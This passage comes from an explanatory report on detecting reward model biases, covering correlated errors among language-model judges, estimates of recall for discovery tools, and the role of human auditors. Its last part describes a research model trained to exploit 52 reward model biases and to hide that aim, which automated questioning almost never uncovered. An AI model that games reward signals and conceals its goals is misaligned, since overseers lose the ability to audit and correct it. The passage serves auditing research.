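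Gorbett and colleagues found a similar problem with a standard statistical method that estimates models' error rates from how often they agree. The method assumes that errors are independent, and on a set of film reviews it usually underestimated how often two models accepted the same false claim. Gorbett and colleagues also proved that more unlabeled data can't reveal all shared errors without further assumptions.

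Other problems can push the overlap estimate in either direction. If one tool is good at finding odd spacing and the other at finding flattery, their findings will overlap little and the estimate will be too high. False finds also raise it, because a second tool is unlikely to repeat them. The estimate also depends on whether researchers count "verbosity padding" and "length bias" as the same bias. Counting them separately could reduce the overlap from six to five, which would raise the estimate from 20 to 24. For two tools built on similar language models, though, the estimate is best treated as a rough minimum.

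### Ways to widen the search

Using several model families should help more with proposing biases than with judging them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A vote loses these rare correct answers, but a discovery tool can test every model's proposals on counterfactual pairs, so a bias can be tested even if only one model proposes it. A bad proposal uses some computation and then fails the test.

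Judges can't be combined as simply, because someone still has to decide which verdict is right. The judge should at least be unrelated to the language model that wrote the debiasing data, and people should check a sample of its verdicts. Li and colleagues found that telling a judge to avoid favoritism didn't reduce it, but adjusting the judge's scores with a separate calibration set reduced the measured bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

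Using a model's internal features avoids the need to guess a bias in advance, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, classifiers that read models' internal activity shared mistakes on 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for the models' text outputs. The classifiers shared fewer mistakes because they were more accurate, and their errors were at least as correlated. They were trained on labeled claims, so the result may not apply to sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels. However, a language model usually labels an autoencoder's features, so developers should also read the underlying passages.

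Adversarial search can also find responses that nobody would have described, but only ones that its policy writes and that its second reward model or detector flags as bad. Simple programs avoid these limits for some biases. A program can triple the spaces, replace letters with lookalikes or append a piece of code, none of which should raise the score much. No language model has to propose, make or judge the change. A test of this kind exposed Crome's weakness with appended code. But someone has to think of the edits, and a program can't easily add an invented quotation or a condescending remark.

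People's mistakes are less alike than language models' mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In Kohli's study, human annotators provided the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. Human auditors would probably not have thought to check for triple spaces, so they can't replace automated search. They are most useful for deciding whether a discovered preference is undesirable and for examining high-scoring responses that no language model can explain.

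Faults in trained policies provide the most independent evidence, because people notice them without a discovery tool. Eisenstein and colleagues noticed the lists and missing numbers by comparing policies' outputs with the original data, and OpenAI noticed the goblins in the same general way. This evidence comes late and covers only biases that training has amplified, but a developer could still use it to test a tool. They could trace ten such faults to a reward model, run a tool that has no information about them, and count how many it finds. Finding four would suggest a recall of about 40% for conspicuous faults, and probably less for subtle ones.

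Anthropic has created another possible test with known answers. In an earlier exercise, four teams investigated a model that researchers had trained to exploit reward model biases while hiding that aim. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) released a version based on Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases, such as a preference for giving a country's population in brackets, and then trained it to exploit most of them. It also learned to exploit biases left out of this second round of training. After they trained it further to conceal its aim, automated questioning almost never revealed that aim. One sparse autoencoder feature was active when the model exploited several of the biases, but it also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, and nobody tested whether it would have led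 an auditor to the answer.

This exercise tests audits of a policy, and no real reward model has all 52 biases. But researchers could build one that does by adding points to an ordinary reward model's score whenever a response shows one of the biases. They could then count how many biases a discovery tool finds and how many a debiasing method removes, and check whether both miss the same ones. Because the documents are public, newer language models may have been trained on them, so a fair test would need a new, unpublished list of biases.
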